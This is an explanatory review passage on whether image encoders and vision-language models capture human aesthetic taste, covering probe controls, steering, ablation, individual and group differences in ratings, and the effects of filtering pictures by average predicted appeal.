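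Testing on held-out pictures can show that a probe has memorised single photographs, but not that it has memorised a score for each kind of photograph. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to measure the second kind of memorising. Its probes predicted each word's part of speech from the vectors that ELMo, an early language model, produced for the words of a sentence. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always be a 7. ELMo can't have learned anything about these labels, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

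Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on a control task with random labels. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Its advantage over the linear probe was almost entirely in memorising the random labels, so the nonlinear readouts that did so well with DINOv3 on AVA would need this check more than the linear probes do.

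Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 points against 26.0). Studies of beauty ratings usually pick a network's best layer by accuracy alone.

Giving each group of similar pictures a random Common Interestingness (CI) score would be the same kind of control, with groups in place of words. Only the 0.575 in the table is a real result; the other figures are invented to show two ways the check could turn out.

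| Scores to predict | R² if the probe mostly memorises groups | R² if it mostly reads a shared feature |
|---|---|---|
| Real CI scores | 0.575 | 0.575 |
| One random score per group | 0.520 | 0.150 |
| Selectivity | 0.055 | 0.425 |

The published result is compatible with either column.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts that probes need controls but objects to the design of Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label. The best strategy is to memorise each word's label and guess the most common label for unfamiliar words, which is unlike any real language task.

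The CI version of the control would have a related fault. Real scores vary smoothly, since forests and sunsets both score high, whereas random scores jump between neighbouring groups and may be harder to fit for that reason alone, so high selectivity could reflect the smoothness of the real scores. A fairer control might pick a random direction in CLIP's vector space and score each group by its average position along it. These scores would vary as smoothly as real ones but would not depend on what anyone likes. If a probe on Qwen3-VL predicted them as well as it predicts CI, common interest would be no easier to read from the model than an arbitrary property of the pictures' content.

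Another check is to compare the trained model with an untrained network. The image encoders passed this check easily on beauty ratings. The comparison is worth making for the CI score too, because untrained networks often predict brain responses to pictures fairly well, as Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) point out in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*.

The other check is to fit the probe on very little data, because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a long list of separate facts. When Hewitt and Liang cut their 39,832 training sentences to about a tenth or a hundredth, part-of-speech probes became more selective with little loss of accuracy. The CI probe was fitted on about 24 photographs from each group. If it were fitted on 60 photographs, each from a different group, it would have no examples from the remaining 59 groups and could predict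 their scores only from something they share with the first 60. A probe that still did well would be much better evidence than one fitted on 2,800 photographs.

### Reading the kind of picture instead of its appeal

A probe can pass these checks and still read something that merely goes with beauty. Suppose people rate 100 landscapes and 100 street scenes on a seven-point scale. The landscapes average 5.5 and the street scenes 3.5, and within each set the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.7. The variance between the two sets is 1, the variance within them is 0.49, and the total is 1.49. A probe that only tells landscapes from streets, and predicts the average for each, has

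R² = 1 / 1.49 = 0.67

and a correlation of 0.82 with people's ratings. Among the landscapes alone it predicts nothing, because it gives them all the same score.

A selectivity test can reveal this probe's weakness only if the control task is designed to detect it. If researchers shuffle the ratings among all 200 pictures, the control score falls to about zero and the probe appears perfectly selective. That result would show only that the representation encodes something related to the ratings, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes the property in question.

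*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls that would suit pictures well. Its probes predict which internal states from a language model's chain of written reasoning will succeed when researchers patch them back into the model. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising the position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps the effect of position and removes any other pattern. All 50 of the main probes scored higher than this second control, with an average difference in area under the curve of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another.

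For pictures, the control would use scene type instead of position. Researchers would shuffle the ratings within each scene type, so that landscapes swap ratings only with other landscapes, then compare the real probe with one fitted to the shuffled ratings. In the example above, both probes would perform equally well. This control doesn't work for the CI score, which doesn't vary within a group. It requires ratings of individual pictures, which OASIS, AVA and AADB all include.

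Probes on image encoders predicted beauty within landscapes and within faces, but a probe fitted to faces was nearly useless on other kinds of pictures. This suggests that beauty depends on several partly separate cues, each tied to a kind of picture, more than on a single feature that all beautiful pictures share.

The same difficulty affects finer attributes. Raters who admire a photograph may give it high marks for light, colour and composition, so a probe for "light" could succeed by detecting general quality. In the PARA photograph collection, the attribute scores correlate so strongly that Ryu and Yanaka based their main analysis on the AADB collection, where the scores are more independent.

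A probe that relies on scene type may still capture part of why people like a picture, for example that it shows a mountain lake. But to show that the model has a general representation of interest or beauty, a probe must also work on kinds of pictures it was not fitted on, and nobody has reported such a test for the CI score.

### Whether the model uses what a probe can read

Information can sit in a network's vectors without affecting anything the network does. To find out, researchers can remove it and see what changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, developed this method on BERT, a language model from Google that learned by filling in hidden words. They first fit a linear probe with weights w, then subtract from each vector h the part that lies along w:

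h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

The new vector satisfies w·h′ = 0, so that probe gives the same value for every word. A new probe may still find the property along another direction, so Elazar and colleagues repeat the procedure until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then pass the altered vectors to the part of BERT that predicts words.

Deleting anything from a vector may do damage, so a control experiment deletes the same number of random directions. Before any deletion, BERT filled in 57% to 58% of the hidden words correctly.

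| Property of the word | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of always guessing the commonest label | Words filled in after removing the property | Words filled in after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad part of speech | 84.4% | 31.8% | 33.3% | 54.6% |
| Type of named entity | 90.7% | 86.1% | 48.4% | 56.9% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5% | 59.3% | 56.9% | 57.5% |
| End of a phrase | 83.2% | 58.5% | 56.2% | 57.3% |
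| Grammatical relation | 71.2% | 11.4% | 4.7% | 4.7% |

Probes identify parts of speech and the starts of phrases with almost the same accuracy, but removing information about parts of speech lowered BERT's score by over 23 points, while removing information about phrase starts lowered it by less than one. In the last row, random deletions did exactly as much harm as removing grammatical relations, because removing those relations took so many deletions. That result therefore doesn't show whether BERT uses grammatical relations.

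When BERT could see the word it had to produce, removing information about phrase boundaries improved its predictions very slightly. In this setting, the correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance to BERT's predictions was only about 0.09. That estimate is rough because it covers only six properties, but it doesn't support the idea that a model relies on the information a probe can easily read.

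Removing a property's direction from a model deletes only what a linear probe can find, so the model might still use the property in a nonlinear form. Removal also deletes whatever correlates with the property. Taking the CI direction out of Qwen3-VL would presumably remove part of the difference between landscapes and figurines, and the model's choices might change because it no longer recognised the landscape. Researchers would have to check that it still named the contents of pictures correctly.

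A linear probe can predict aesthetic scores about as well when the prompt is unrelated to aesthetics, but whether the model uses this information may depend on the prompt. The information might have no effect on a description of a photograph, for example, but affect the answer when someone asks which of two photographs is more interesting.

### Steering along a direction

The opposite test, called steering, is to add a direction and look for an effect. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) first decodes from a VLM's vectors which object in a picture a question refers to. It notes that accurate decoding doesn't show that the model uses this information, so it then steers the vectors to test whether the answers change. It concludes that the representations causally affect the answers.

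Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, come closest to testing something like taste. For each concept they took 100 pairs of images, one with the concept and one without. They subtracted the model's activity for the second from its activity for the first and averaged the differences to get a vector v. While the model was processing another input, they replaced its activity h in one layer with

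h + αv

They set α to 1, which made the push as large as the average natural difference between the paired images, and counted how often the model's text then expressed the concept. At the most responsive layer of Qwen3-VL-8B, the text did so in 61% of cases for objects such as cats and 56% for emotions such as happiness, but in 29% for visual styles such as cartoons and only 17% for abstract ideas such as justice.

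Beauty and interest were not among the four classes, and it isn't obvious which one each would resemble. The emotion result does show that the model's wording can depend on a direction connected with feeling, but making a model write "happy" is easier than changing its judgement of a picture. Deng and colleagues also subtracted concept vectors and found that this could suppress the word in the text while related activity inside the model rose, so a model that stops mentioning a concept may still represent it.

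A direction for interest would need particular care because widely liked pictures often show scenery. If adding the direction to a photograph of a car park made Qwen3-VL mention trees, the direction would evidently represent scenery as well as appeal, or instead of it. A better experiment would show the model two photographs of the same kind, ask which is more interesting, and add the direction only to the vectors for one of them. If the direction represents interest, the model should become more likely to choose that photograph, but its description of what the photograph shows should stay the same. The control would be random directions of equal length, and each pair should appear in both orders.

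The steering direction could come straight from a probe. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) describes how to do this for properties such as which way an object faces. Its probes work on rescaled activity, so each weight must be divided by the spread of the activity it applies to, which puts the direction on the model's own scale. The researchers then ask the model to describe the same image briefly, with and without steering.

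No published experiment seems to have removed or steered a direction for beauty or interest in a VLM. The tools exist, the models are openly available and the CI directions are already computed, so the third premise is untested mainly because no one has tried to test it.

Researchers can also intervene on image generators, but there too a feature that can be read may not work as a control. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this point in *D-Scope*, where they search generators for features that correspond to 100 concepts and try to steer pictures with them. They use SigLIP 2 both to match features with concepts and to score the steered pictures. If an experiment on beauty used one aesthetic predictor for both steps, steering could raise the predictor's score without making the pictures more beautiful, so the experiment would need human raters to show an improvement.

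### Predicting people without working like them

Even if a model used its information about appeal, it might reach human-like answers differently from the way people do. Bowers and colleagues cite an example from Guest and Martin, in which a digital clock perfectly predicts the reading of a mechanical clock though the two share no mechanism.

They also describe a vision experiment in which this happened. Researchers added small patches of pixels to photographs, at positions that revealed the object's category, and trained a network to classify the pictures. The network learned to rely on the patches. The researchers then measured how similar the network's responses to different pictures were to one another, and compared this pattern of similarities with the pattern in recordings from a monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a brain area important for recognising objects. For some arrangements of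 the patches, the match was as close as for networks that had learned from natural photographs. A close match therefore can't by itself rule out that a network uses a completely different strategy from the brain. The experiment doesn't show how often such matches arise by accident, because the researchers chose arrangements to favour this result.

Bowers and colleagues also cite a finding that networks whose activity varies along more independent dimensions predict brain responses better, whatever their training or architecture, because the regression has more features to combine. Some encoders might do better than others in linear probes of beauty ratings for the same reason. A comparison between CLIP and vision-only networks would have to account for this before concluding that either sees pictures more as people do.

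*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) shows that better-performing networks can be less similar to primate vision. In one widely used benchmark, networks that classified ImageNet pictures more accurately also predicted the responses of monkey brain cells better, up to an accuracy of about 70%. At that point they explained roughly half of the variation in the responses. Among still more accurate networks, the predictions got worse. In a second set of recordings, a 2023 network that outperformed people at classifying pictures predicted the cells' responses no better than a small 2019 network. Linsley and colleagues suspect that the newer networks use backgrounds, textures and other cues that people rely on less.

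These results show that a more capable model doesn't necessarily process images more like people do. But they concern object recognition, so they don't show that better encoders match human aesthetic preferences less well. Linsley and colleagues restored much of the similarity by training networks on maps of the regions that people find important. Because this method trains on human data, it can't show that alignment arises without such data.

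Some vision scientists think Bowers and colleagues ask too much of current networks. In *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023) reply that networks develop quickly and often overcome their limitations. They want a model of vision to predict, explain and work on actual images, without favouring one goal at the expense of the others. In their response to commentators, Bowers and colleagues say they do not want to abandon neural networks, but insist that explanation should come before prediction. Both sides could accept a probe as a start, but they disagree about how much a high score counts when no one has tested the reason for it.

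To test why a network matches people's responses, an experiment has to change one thing and leave the rest alone. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) describes a network that seemed to classify shapes as people do. When experimenters swapped the upper and lower parts of a shape without changing the parts themselves, people changed their answers but the network did not, because it had been tracking the parts and not their arrangement.

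Researchers could do the same with photographs, for example by tilting a horizon, cropping a subject awkwardly or scattering litter on a beach. They could then ask people to rate both versions and compare the change in ratings with the change in the probe's prediction. If the prediction falls as much as the ratings do, the model and people respond to the same feature. Ryu and Yanaka also altered photographs, but did not compare the changes in the probes' predictions with people's responses.

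Abe and colleagues found that models' reports of bodily sensations did not match people's. This is only weak evidence against a shared mechanism, because a model has no body to report on.

### Representing a preference and having one

A successful linear probe shows that a network's vectors contain information about people's taste, but it doesn't establish whether the network itself has preferences. The vectors could hold this information in the same way a shop's sales records do. A simple formula can extract a great deal from those records about what customers like, even though the records have no preferences.

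Conwell and colleagues called the networks "affectless" in the title of the 2021 preprint of their journal study. Their point was that systems without feelings predict people's feelings about pictures well, which would be impossible if prediction required sharing the feeling. The vision-only networks in that study also don't choose, rank or recommend anything, so they have no behaviour that could show a preference.

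A VLM can choose between pictures when asked, but its choices would count as preferences, even in a thin, behavioural sense, only if they stayed the same when the order or wording changed. GPT-4o chose whichever photograph came second in over a third of pairs. Researchers would also need to separate the model's own leaning from its estimate of what people would say, because "Which is more interesting?" can elicit both. They could ask for each separately, or have the model select pictures for some other purpose and see whether it favours appealing ones unprompted. If it did, removing the direction for appeal should weaken the tendency. No result from a probe bears on whether such a system would also enjoy the pictures.

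### What the defenders claim

Much of this criticism doesn't apply to Conwell and colleagues, because they make a much weaker claim than shared taste, which they call representational sufficiency. If a linear formula on a network's features predicts beauty ratings, they argue, then whatever the brain does to produce those ratings "need not be any more sophisticated than a single affine transformation" of similar features. An affine transformation is a weighted sum plus a constant, the same formula as the probe. The argument concerns only what would be enough to produce the ratings, so it doesn't depend on whether the network uses the information or whether people get their ratings by another route.

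Most of the predictable variation in average ratings of ordinary photographs can be explained without memory, reflection or feeling at the moment of looking. A linear probe can predict it from a single pass through an image encoder, which provides none of these. The rest of the predictable variation may depend on something more.

The sufficiency argument also explains little about the weights, which come from people's ratings and turn the network's description of a picture into a valuation. Something must do this in a person too, whether evolution, experience or feeling, and the argument doesn't establish what it is. The preprint's abstract goes further and proposes that perception may be a sufficient foundation for the experience of beauty. But the ratings only record how people score that experience, so predicting them from the network's features doesn't show that those features are enough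 to produce the experience.

Immertreu and colleagues used six methods to find a direction, and the methods agree. This partly addresses the worry about what the probe itself contributes. The difference of means has no weights to tune, so it has far less freedom to exploit accidents in the data than a regression with 4,096 weights. If both find nearly the same direction, the result isn't an artefact of one fitting procedure. But all six methods would also agree if they had found the direction that separates scenery from clutter, so their agreement doesn't show what the direction means.

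Their second comparison mostly repeats the agreement already found between the methods' readings, so it neither strengthens nor weakens the case. For each method, they calculated how far apart every two pictures lie along its direction, then correlated these distances between methods. The correlations ran from 0.15 to 0.81 in the middle of the image encoder and from 0.16 to 0.97 late in the language model. Immertreu and colleagues infer that the methods capture complementary aspects of a distributed structure, but distances should correlate less strongly than the readings themselves. If two sets of readings follow a normal distribution and correlate at 0.49, the distances will correlate at only about 0.21, and a correlation of 0.99 becomes 0.97. Applied to the correlations they report between readings, this rule predicts ranges of 0.12 to 0.82 and 0.21 to 0.97, very close to the ones they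 found.

The table sets out what each claim would need and how much of it researchers have supplied.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| A linear formula on the network's vectors predicts average human scores | Accurate predictions for held-out pictures, clearly better than from an untrained network | Yes for beauty ratings; for the CI score, without the untrained network |
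| The vectors represent appeal, not just the kind of picture | Success within categories, on unfamiliar categories and against matched control tasks | In part for beauty; not for the CI score |
| The model uses this information in its judgements | Removal and steering that change its choices but not its recognition of the contents | None found |
| The model judges pictures by the same features as people | Controlled changes to pictures that shift human ratings and model judgements alike | Very little |
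| The model has a preference of its own | Stable choices that favour appealing pictures without a request to predict people's taste | None found, and a probe could not supply it |

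## Whose taste and whose gaze the models capture

Most human scores that researchers predict from VLMs and image encoders are averages over many people. A model that predicts such an average fits any one person better when those people agree more, and its fit to other groups depends on who supplied the ratings.

### Shared taste, private taste and noise

Psychologists split person j's rating of picture i into parts:

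rating = overall mean + sᵢ + gⱼ + pᵢⱼ + noise

Here sᵢ is how far above or below the mean people in general rate picture i, and gⱼ is how generously person j rates everything. pᵢⱼ is how much more or less person j likes picture i than the other two terms predict. The variance of s measures shared taste, and the variance of p measures private taste. Private taste can be separated from noise only if each person rates the same pictures at least twice, for example a week apart, because an unusual preference that reflects taste will recur.

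Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More*, applied this method to facial attractiveness. In his first experiment, 31 people rated 77 faces on a seven-point scale, then rated them again a week later. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, did the same with 95 women, 100 abstract artworks and 100 male faces. About half of the women rated by their own taste, and the table uses their results. The table gives each part's share of the total variance, apart from small differences between sessions.

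| | Faces (Hönekopp) | Faces (Leder and colleagues) | Abstract art (Leder and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared taste | 34.0% | 44.7% | 15.9% |
| Private taste | 32.7% | 25.7% | 46.5% |
| General generosity | 12.6% | 9.9% | 13.2% |
| Noise | 18.2% | 18.2% | 22.6% |
| Private taste ÷ (private + shared) | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.74 |

For faces, private taste matters about as much as shared taste or somewhat less, but for abstract art it accounts for about three-quarters of the two combined. Some people's tendency to give higher ratings overall may also partly reflect taste, because in a later experiment by Hönekopp, people who gave higher ratings tended to look at the faces for longer.

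The average ratings were still very reliable, at 0.95 for Hönekopp's faces and 0.92 for the abstract art, although one woman's ratings of the art correlated with another's at only about 0.20. Hönekopp argued that psychologists had misread such high reliabilities as proof that people largely agree. With eighty raters, the averages would have a reliability of 0.90 even if the raters' individual ratings correlated at just 0.10 with one another.

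The split between private and shared taste also depends on the pictures. When Hönekopp kept only faces with middling average ratings, the private share rose to 84%, and when he kept only those with high or low averages, it fell to 35%. The variance from private taste was nearly the same in both sets (0.64 and 0.68), but the variance from shared taste was 0.13 in the first and 1.26 in the second. The OASIS photographs range from pleasant to unpleasant, so people's tastes will look more alike on them than on a set of uniformly attractive pictures.

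Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*, compared five kinds of picture. They measured agreement by correlating each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's. Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024), in *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, recalculated the results from the published data:

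| Kind of picture | Agreement with the average of the others |
|---|---|
| Faces | 0.85 |
| Landscapes | 0.60 |
| Interior architecture | 0.40 |
| Exterior architecture | 0.38 |
| Artworks | 0.31 |

Squaring these values gives a rough correlation between two individuals, about 0.72 for faces, 0.36 for landscapes and 0.10 for artworks. People were about equally consistent with themselves on all five kinds, so carelessness doesn't explain why they agreed less about art. *Beautiful nature* (2018), from the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, reports the same order when people could press keys rapidly to keep a picture on the screen.

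Vessel and colleagues suggest that faces and landscapes matter in everyday life in similar ways for everyone, while responses to art and buildings depend more on personal experience. Given Hönekopp's findings, the difference could also arise partly because average appeal varied more widely within some sets than others. Computer predictions follow a similar pattern. In *Visual features explain dynamic aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content*, models that predicted beauty ratings from visual features generalized less well between viewers for the painted film *Loving Vincent* than for the nature film *Home*.

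### From the average to one person

The OASIS beauty ratings show how far a good prediction of the average can be from a good prediction of one person. With their reliability of 0.988 and a round 100 raters per picture, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the correlation ρ between two single raters:

0.988 = 100ρ / (1 + 99ρ), so ρ = 0.988 / (100 − 99 × 0.988) = 0.45

(With 105 raters, the middle of the actual range, the result is 0.44.)

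One person's ratings then correlate with the average of an unlimited crowd at √0.45, or 0.67. A model that explains 80% of the explainable variance, slightly less than the OpenAI encoders tested by Conwell and colleagues, correlates with that same average at about √0.80, or 0.89. Its expected correlation with one person is the product:

0.89 × 0.67 = 0.60

The model therefore explains 80% of the variance in the crowd's taste but only 36% in one person's ratings. Even a perfect model of the crowd's taste would have a correlation of only 0.67 with one person's ratings. A model fitted perfectly to that person could reach the square root of the correlation between their first and second ratings. If people rated these photographs as consistently as Hönekopp's participants rated faces (0.74), that limit would be 0.86.

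The calculation assumes that the model's errors are unrelated to the person's private taste. It also assumes that every pair of raters agrees to about the same degree, so 0.60 applies to a typical rater, not an unusual one.

The second assumption fails if the raters belong to groups with different tastes. Suppose 80 of the 100 belong to group A and 20 to group B, and the two groups' shared tastes have equal variance and correlate at 0.5. The overall average then correlates at 0.98 with group A's taste and at 0.65 with group B's. Reliability would not reveal this, because two random halves of the raters would contain roughly the same mix of groups and their averages would still match closely. A model could come near the noise ceiling and still predict group B's taste much less accurately than group A's.

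### Personal ratings of art, fashion and landscape

Hayashi and colleagues built XPASS-Vis to study individual taste across different kinds of picture, and their data can be used to check this reasoning. Their 129 participants each spent about 15 hours rating about 650 items from a pool of 2,345 artworks, 2,082 fashion photographs and 2,099 videos of walks in 101 countries. The videos served as landscapes, and the models received one frame from each. Each item had about 13 ratings on a seven-point scale. Participants also rated 12 items of each kind twice.

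Agreement between two people was low, at 0.24 for art, 0.23 for landscapes and 0.19 for fashion. This measure counts it as disagreement when one person gives higher ratings overall than another. People's first and second ratings correlated at 0.57 to 0.59. People agreed no more about landscapes than about art, whereas Vessel and colleagues found more agreement about landscapes. A possible reason is that the landscapes were frames from walking videos, which may often show streets and buildings and may vary less in average appeal than scenic photographs do.

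Hayashi and colleagues fitted a small readout to frozen encoders to predict the average ratings. They also asked three commercial models, without giving the models any rated examples, to estimate how a group of about 13 ordinary people would rate each picture. The table gives the rank correlations between these predictions and the average ratings. The last row is an estimated noise ceiling, calculated by applying the Spearman-Brown formula to the agreement figures and taking the square root.

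| Predictor | Art | Fashion | Landscape |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.728 | 0.449 | 0.667 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.709 | 0.442 | 0.658 |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | 0.789 | 0.551 | 0.749 |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP | 0.790 | 0.574 | 0.755 |
| GPT-5.4, asked | 0.673 | 0.508 | 0.535 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, asked | 0.724 | 0.494 | 0.554 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, asked | 0.693 | 0.505 | 0.496 |
| Estimated noise ceiling | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

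CLIP training helped much more than the choice of architecture. Hayashi and colleagues credit the captions, but CLIP also learned from far more pictures than the ImageNet networks, and the study tested no encoder trained without captions or labels. Their statement that the commercial models trail every fitted encoder is true of the averages over the three kinds of picture, but not of fashion, where all three commercial models did better than both ImageNet encoders despite having no ratings to learn from.

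Every fitted encoder did worst on fashion. Hayashi and colleagues attribute this mainly to low agreement, which leaves less consistent taste to learn. That seems to be only a small part of the explanation, because noisier averages lower the fashion ceiling by about three points compared with art, while the best encoder's score drops by more than 21. Noise can also hamper the fitting, but probably not by that much. The researchers also suggest that the encoders may have learned from too few fashion pictures, or that what people like about an outfit may be hard to read from a summary of the whole image. These explanations fit the numbers better. CLIP's lead over ImageNet was largest on fashion.

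Predictions for individuals were much weaker. The first row below shows the result for the best CLIP encoder, using the same multiplication as in the OASIS example.

| Prediction of one person's ratings | Art | Fashion | Landscape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from a model of average taste | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Observed for a model of average taste | 0.468 | 0.337 | 0.467 |
| Best personal model | 0.539 | 0.366 | 0.504 |
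| GPT-5.4, given the person's profile | 0.321 | 0.211 | 0.293 |
| Limit set by the person's own consistency | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

The observed values are slightly higher than the expected ones, probably because a correlation within one person isn't affected by how generously that person rates overall, while the agreement figures are. Otherwise the simple formula works well. A model that correlates at 0.79 with average ratings of art correlates at less than 0.5 with a typical person's ratings.

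For art, the personal model closes about a quarter of the gap between average taste and the limit. It closes much less of the gap for fashion. Hayashi and colleagues attribute the improvement to information about each person, such as age, personality and interests. But the personal model also learned from 100 of that person's ratings, and the model of average taste did not, so the comparison can't show that the information helped. Ryu and Yanaka also found that a person's own ratings improve predictions more for art than for ordinary photographs.

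GPT-5.4's results cast further doubt on the value of profiles. By the same formula, its estimates of average ratings should correlate with one person's ratings at about 0.37 for art, 0.25 for fashion and 0.29 for landscapes. Its correlations were no higher when the prompt included the person's age, gender, education, nationality, personality and interests. This may be partly because it had to answer with a whole number from 1 to 7, which loses fine distinctions.

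### The people behind the scores

About two-thirds of the XPASS-Vis participants were Japanese and nearly all the others Chinese. Most had a university degree, and their average age was 29. The CLIP readout predicts their average ratings because Hayashi and colleagues fitted it to them. A readout with different weights on the same encoder might predict another population's average ratings. A successful probe therefore shows that an encoder contains features these raters care about, but not that the encoder is biased towards their taste. When a VLM answers without rated examples, the researcher hasn't chosen a population, and any bias comes from the model's training.

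The Common Interestingness (CI) score is based on a sample of Flickr users. Abdullahu and Grabner report that most of the site's visitors come from the United States, followed by Europe, and that about 60% are male and most are between 25 and 34. The sample may be more skewed than the site's visitors. About 64% of its users gave no gender, but among the rest, men outnumbered women by about three to one. Over a third of the users were listed under US Pacific Time.

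These proportions were nearly the same for widely liked and niche pictures, so the contrast between the two kinds doesn't simply reflect a difference between men's and women's tastes. A kind of picture with a low CI score might score high on a site with different users. Paid online workers chose between paired Flickr photographs, and members of a photography contest site rated the AVA photographs. Neither group is a random sample of the public.

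The gaze data come from fewer people. One of the attention-weight comparisons used 49 students, and the study of GPT-4o's gaze predictions used ten. Samples like these can't show whether a model's attention weights fit older people or viewers in other countries equally well. People may also differ in their personal gaze habits, such as how much they look at faces or text. Both these differences and chance lower the agreement between two viewers' fixation maps. Repeating the measurement would separate these two causes less cleanly than it does for ratings, because people look at a picture differently once they remember it.

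### Differences between cultures and groups

Differences in private taste aren't necessarily cultural. In Hönekopp's second experiment, Asian, Black and Caucasian participants rated faces from all three groups. They gave faces from their own group an average of 3.5 and the others 3.3, a small but statistically significant difference. The private share rose only from 49% in the first experiment to 56%, so most of the disagreement was between individuals rather than between groups. But all the participants lived in or were visiting Germany, so they may have been more alike than people who had never left their own countries.

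The twin study *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* found that relatives' preferences were only slightly more alike than those of unrelated people. This suggests that most differences in which pictures people prefer come from their surroundings and experience, so preferences could also differ between populations.

In *Global urban visual perception varies across demographics and personalities* (2025), people in several countries compared street photographs, and their judgments differed slightly but noticeably between countries. A model trained on earlier human ratings fit the new ones poorly. Its median score was 70% above the participants' median for "beautiful" and 15% above it for "safe". This error would matter little for ranking the streets, but a great deal for counting how many are beautiful.

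Researchers have also tested whether a model's judgements of streets depend on the observer it is told to imitate. *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models* (2026) compared judgements under a neutral prompt with those under prompts that named a cultural identity. Naming an identity shifted scores for qualities such as beauty, safety and boredom by about 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. The models' scores matched those of a program trained on human judgements more closely for some qualities than for others.

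Beneduce, Lepri and Luca (2025), in *Multimodal Large Language Models Predict Urban Safety Perception*, gave four models personas that differed in gender, age and ethnicity and asked them how safe streets in 56 cities looked. They concluded that the models' judgments are not demographically neutral. Personas did not change GPT-4o's choices between ordinary Flickr photographs, at least in pairs where the order of the photographs did not bias its answer. When a persona does change a model's answer, the change may reflect a stereotype rather than how real members of that group would answer.

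*AesBiasBench* (2025) tested more directly whose taste models match by default. It compared the aesthetic judgements of 19 models with those of different groups of raters, without assigning the models an identity. Seventeen models' judgements were closest to women's. When assessing a picture's overall quality, nearly all the models were closest to women aged 22 to 25 with a university education.

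This pattern could come from the models' training or from the sizes of the groups. Suppose any two raters' scores correlate at 0.3, whatever their group. The average score from 50 raters then correlates with the taste they all share at 0.98, and the average from five raters at 0.83. A model that had learned only the shared taste would appear to favour the larger group. A fair test would use the same number of raters from each group, or correct each group's score for its noise ceiling.

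In *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) scored 15 VLMs' critiques of works from six traditions and adjusted the scores to match human experts' ratings. Critiques of Western art consistently scored higher, and the models were better at describing what a work shows than at interpreting it within its culture. These results suggest that a model may have less relevant knowledge to draw on when people's liking for a work depends on knowing its tradition. However, the scores rate the critiques, so they don't show that the models find Western art more beautiful.

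Some results suggest that taste is shared across countries. Abe and colleagues found that models from American companies approximated the average taste of Japanese-speaking participants. In XPASS-Vis, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.724 on the average ratings that mostly Japanese and Chinese raters gave to art. Researchers would need ratings of the same artworks from other groups, such as Americans or Nigerians, to find out whether the model matches those groups better or worse.

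### Using the average to filter, rank and generate

When developers filter pictures by predicted average rating, they lose the most from the kinds that people disagree about. The variances that Leder and colleagues report allow a rough estimate of this effect. Women rated abstract art 3.18 on average and faces 2.97. If ratings roughly follow a normal distribution, a single woman would rate about 14% of the artworks and 11% of the faces above 5. But a filter that requires the average over many women to exceed 5 would keep about 0.4% of the artworks and 3% of the faces. Fewer artworks pass because disagreement pulls their averages towards the middle, although individual viewers like the art at least as much as the faces.

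This may partly explain why the LAION aesthetic predictor scored no abstract painting above 6.5 in Taylor and colleagues' test. The predictor's training pictures may also be a factor, since most were photographs or generated images. The test shows which pictures the filter selects, but not how that selection affects the output of a generator trained on the selected pictures.

Adding more raters makes an artwork's average less noisy, but an artwork that divides raters will still have a middling average. A filter could instead keep pictures that a sizeable minority rates very highly, which requires developers to store the individual ratings as well as the mean.

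People are also poor judges of what others like in art. Leder and colleagues asked the other half of their participants to rate as people in general would. These participants' average ratings correlated with those of the women who gave their own opinion at 0.98 for faces but only 0.64 for abstract art. If developers ask annotators which picture most people would prefer, the answers for art may reflect a mistaken idea of popular taste. A VLM that learned about art from what people assume others like could reproduce the same error.

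Abdullahu and Grabner give a small example of such an assumption. They asked OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 to show the contrast between interesting and uninteresting. It filled the interesting half of the picture with colours and objects and left the other half sparse and grey. Yet the kinds of picture that Flickr users favourited most widely include black-and-white photographs and nearly empty ones, such as raindrops on a window.
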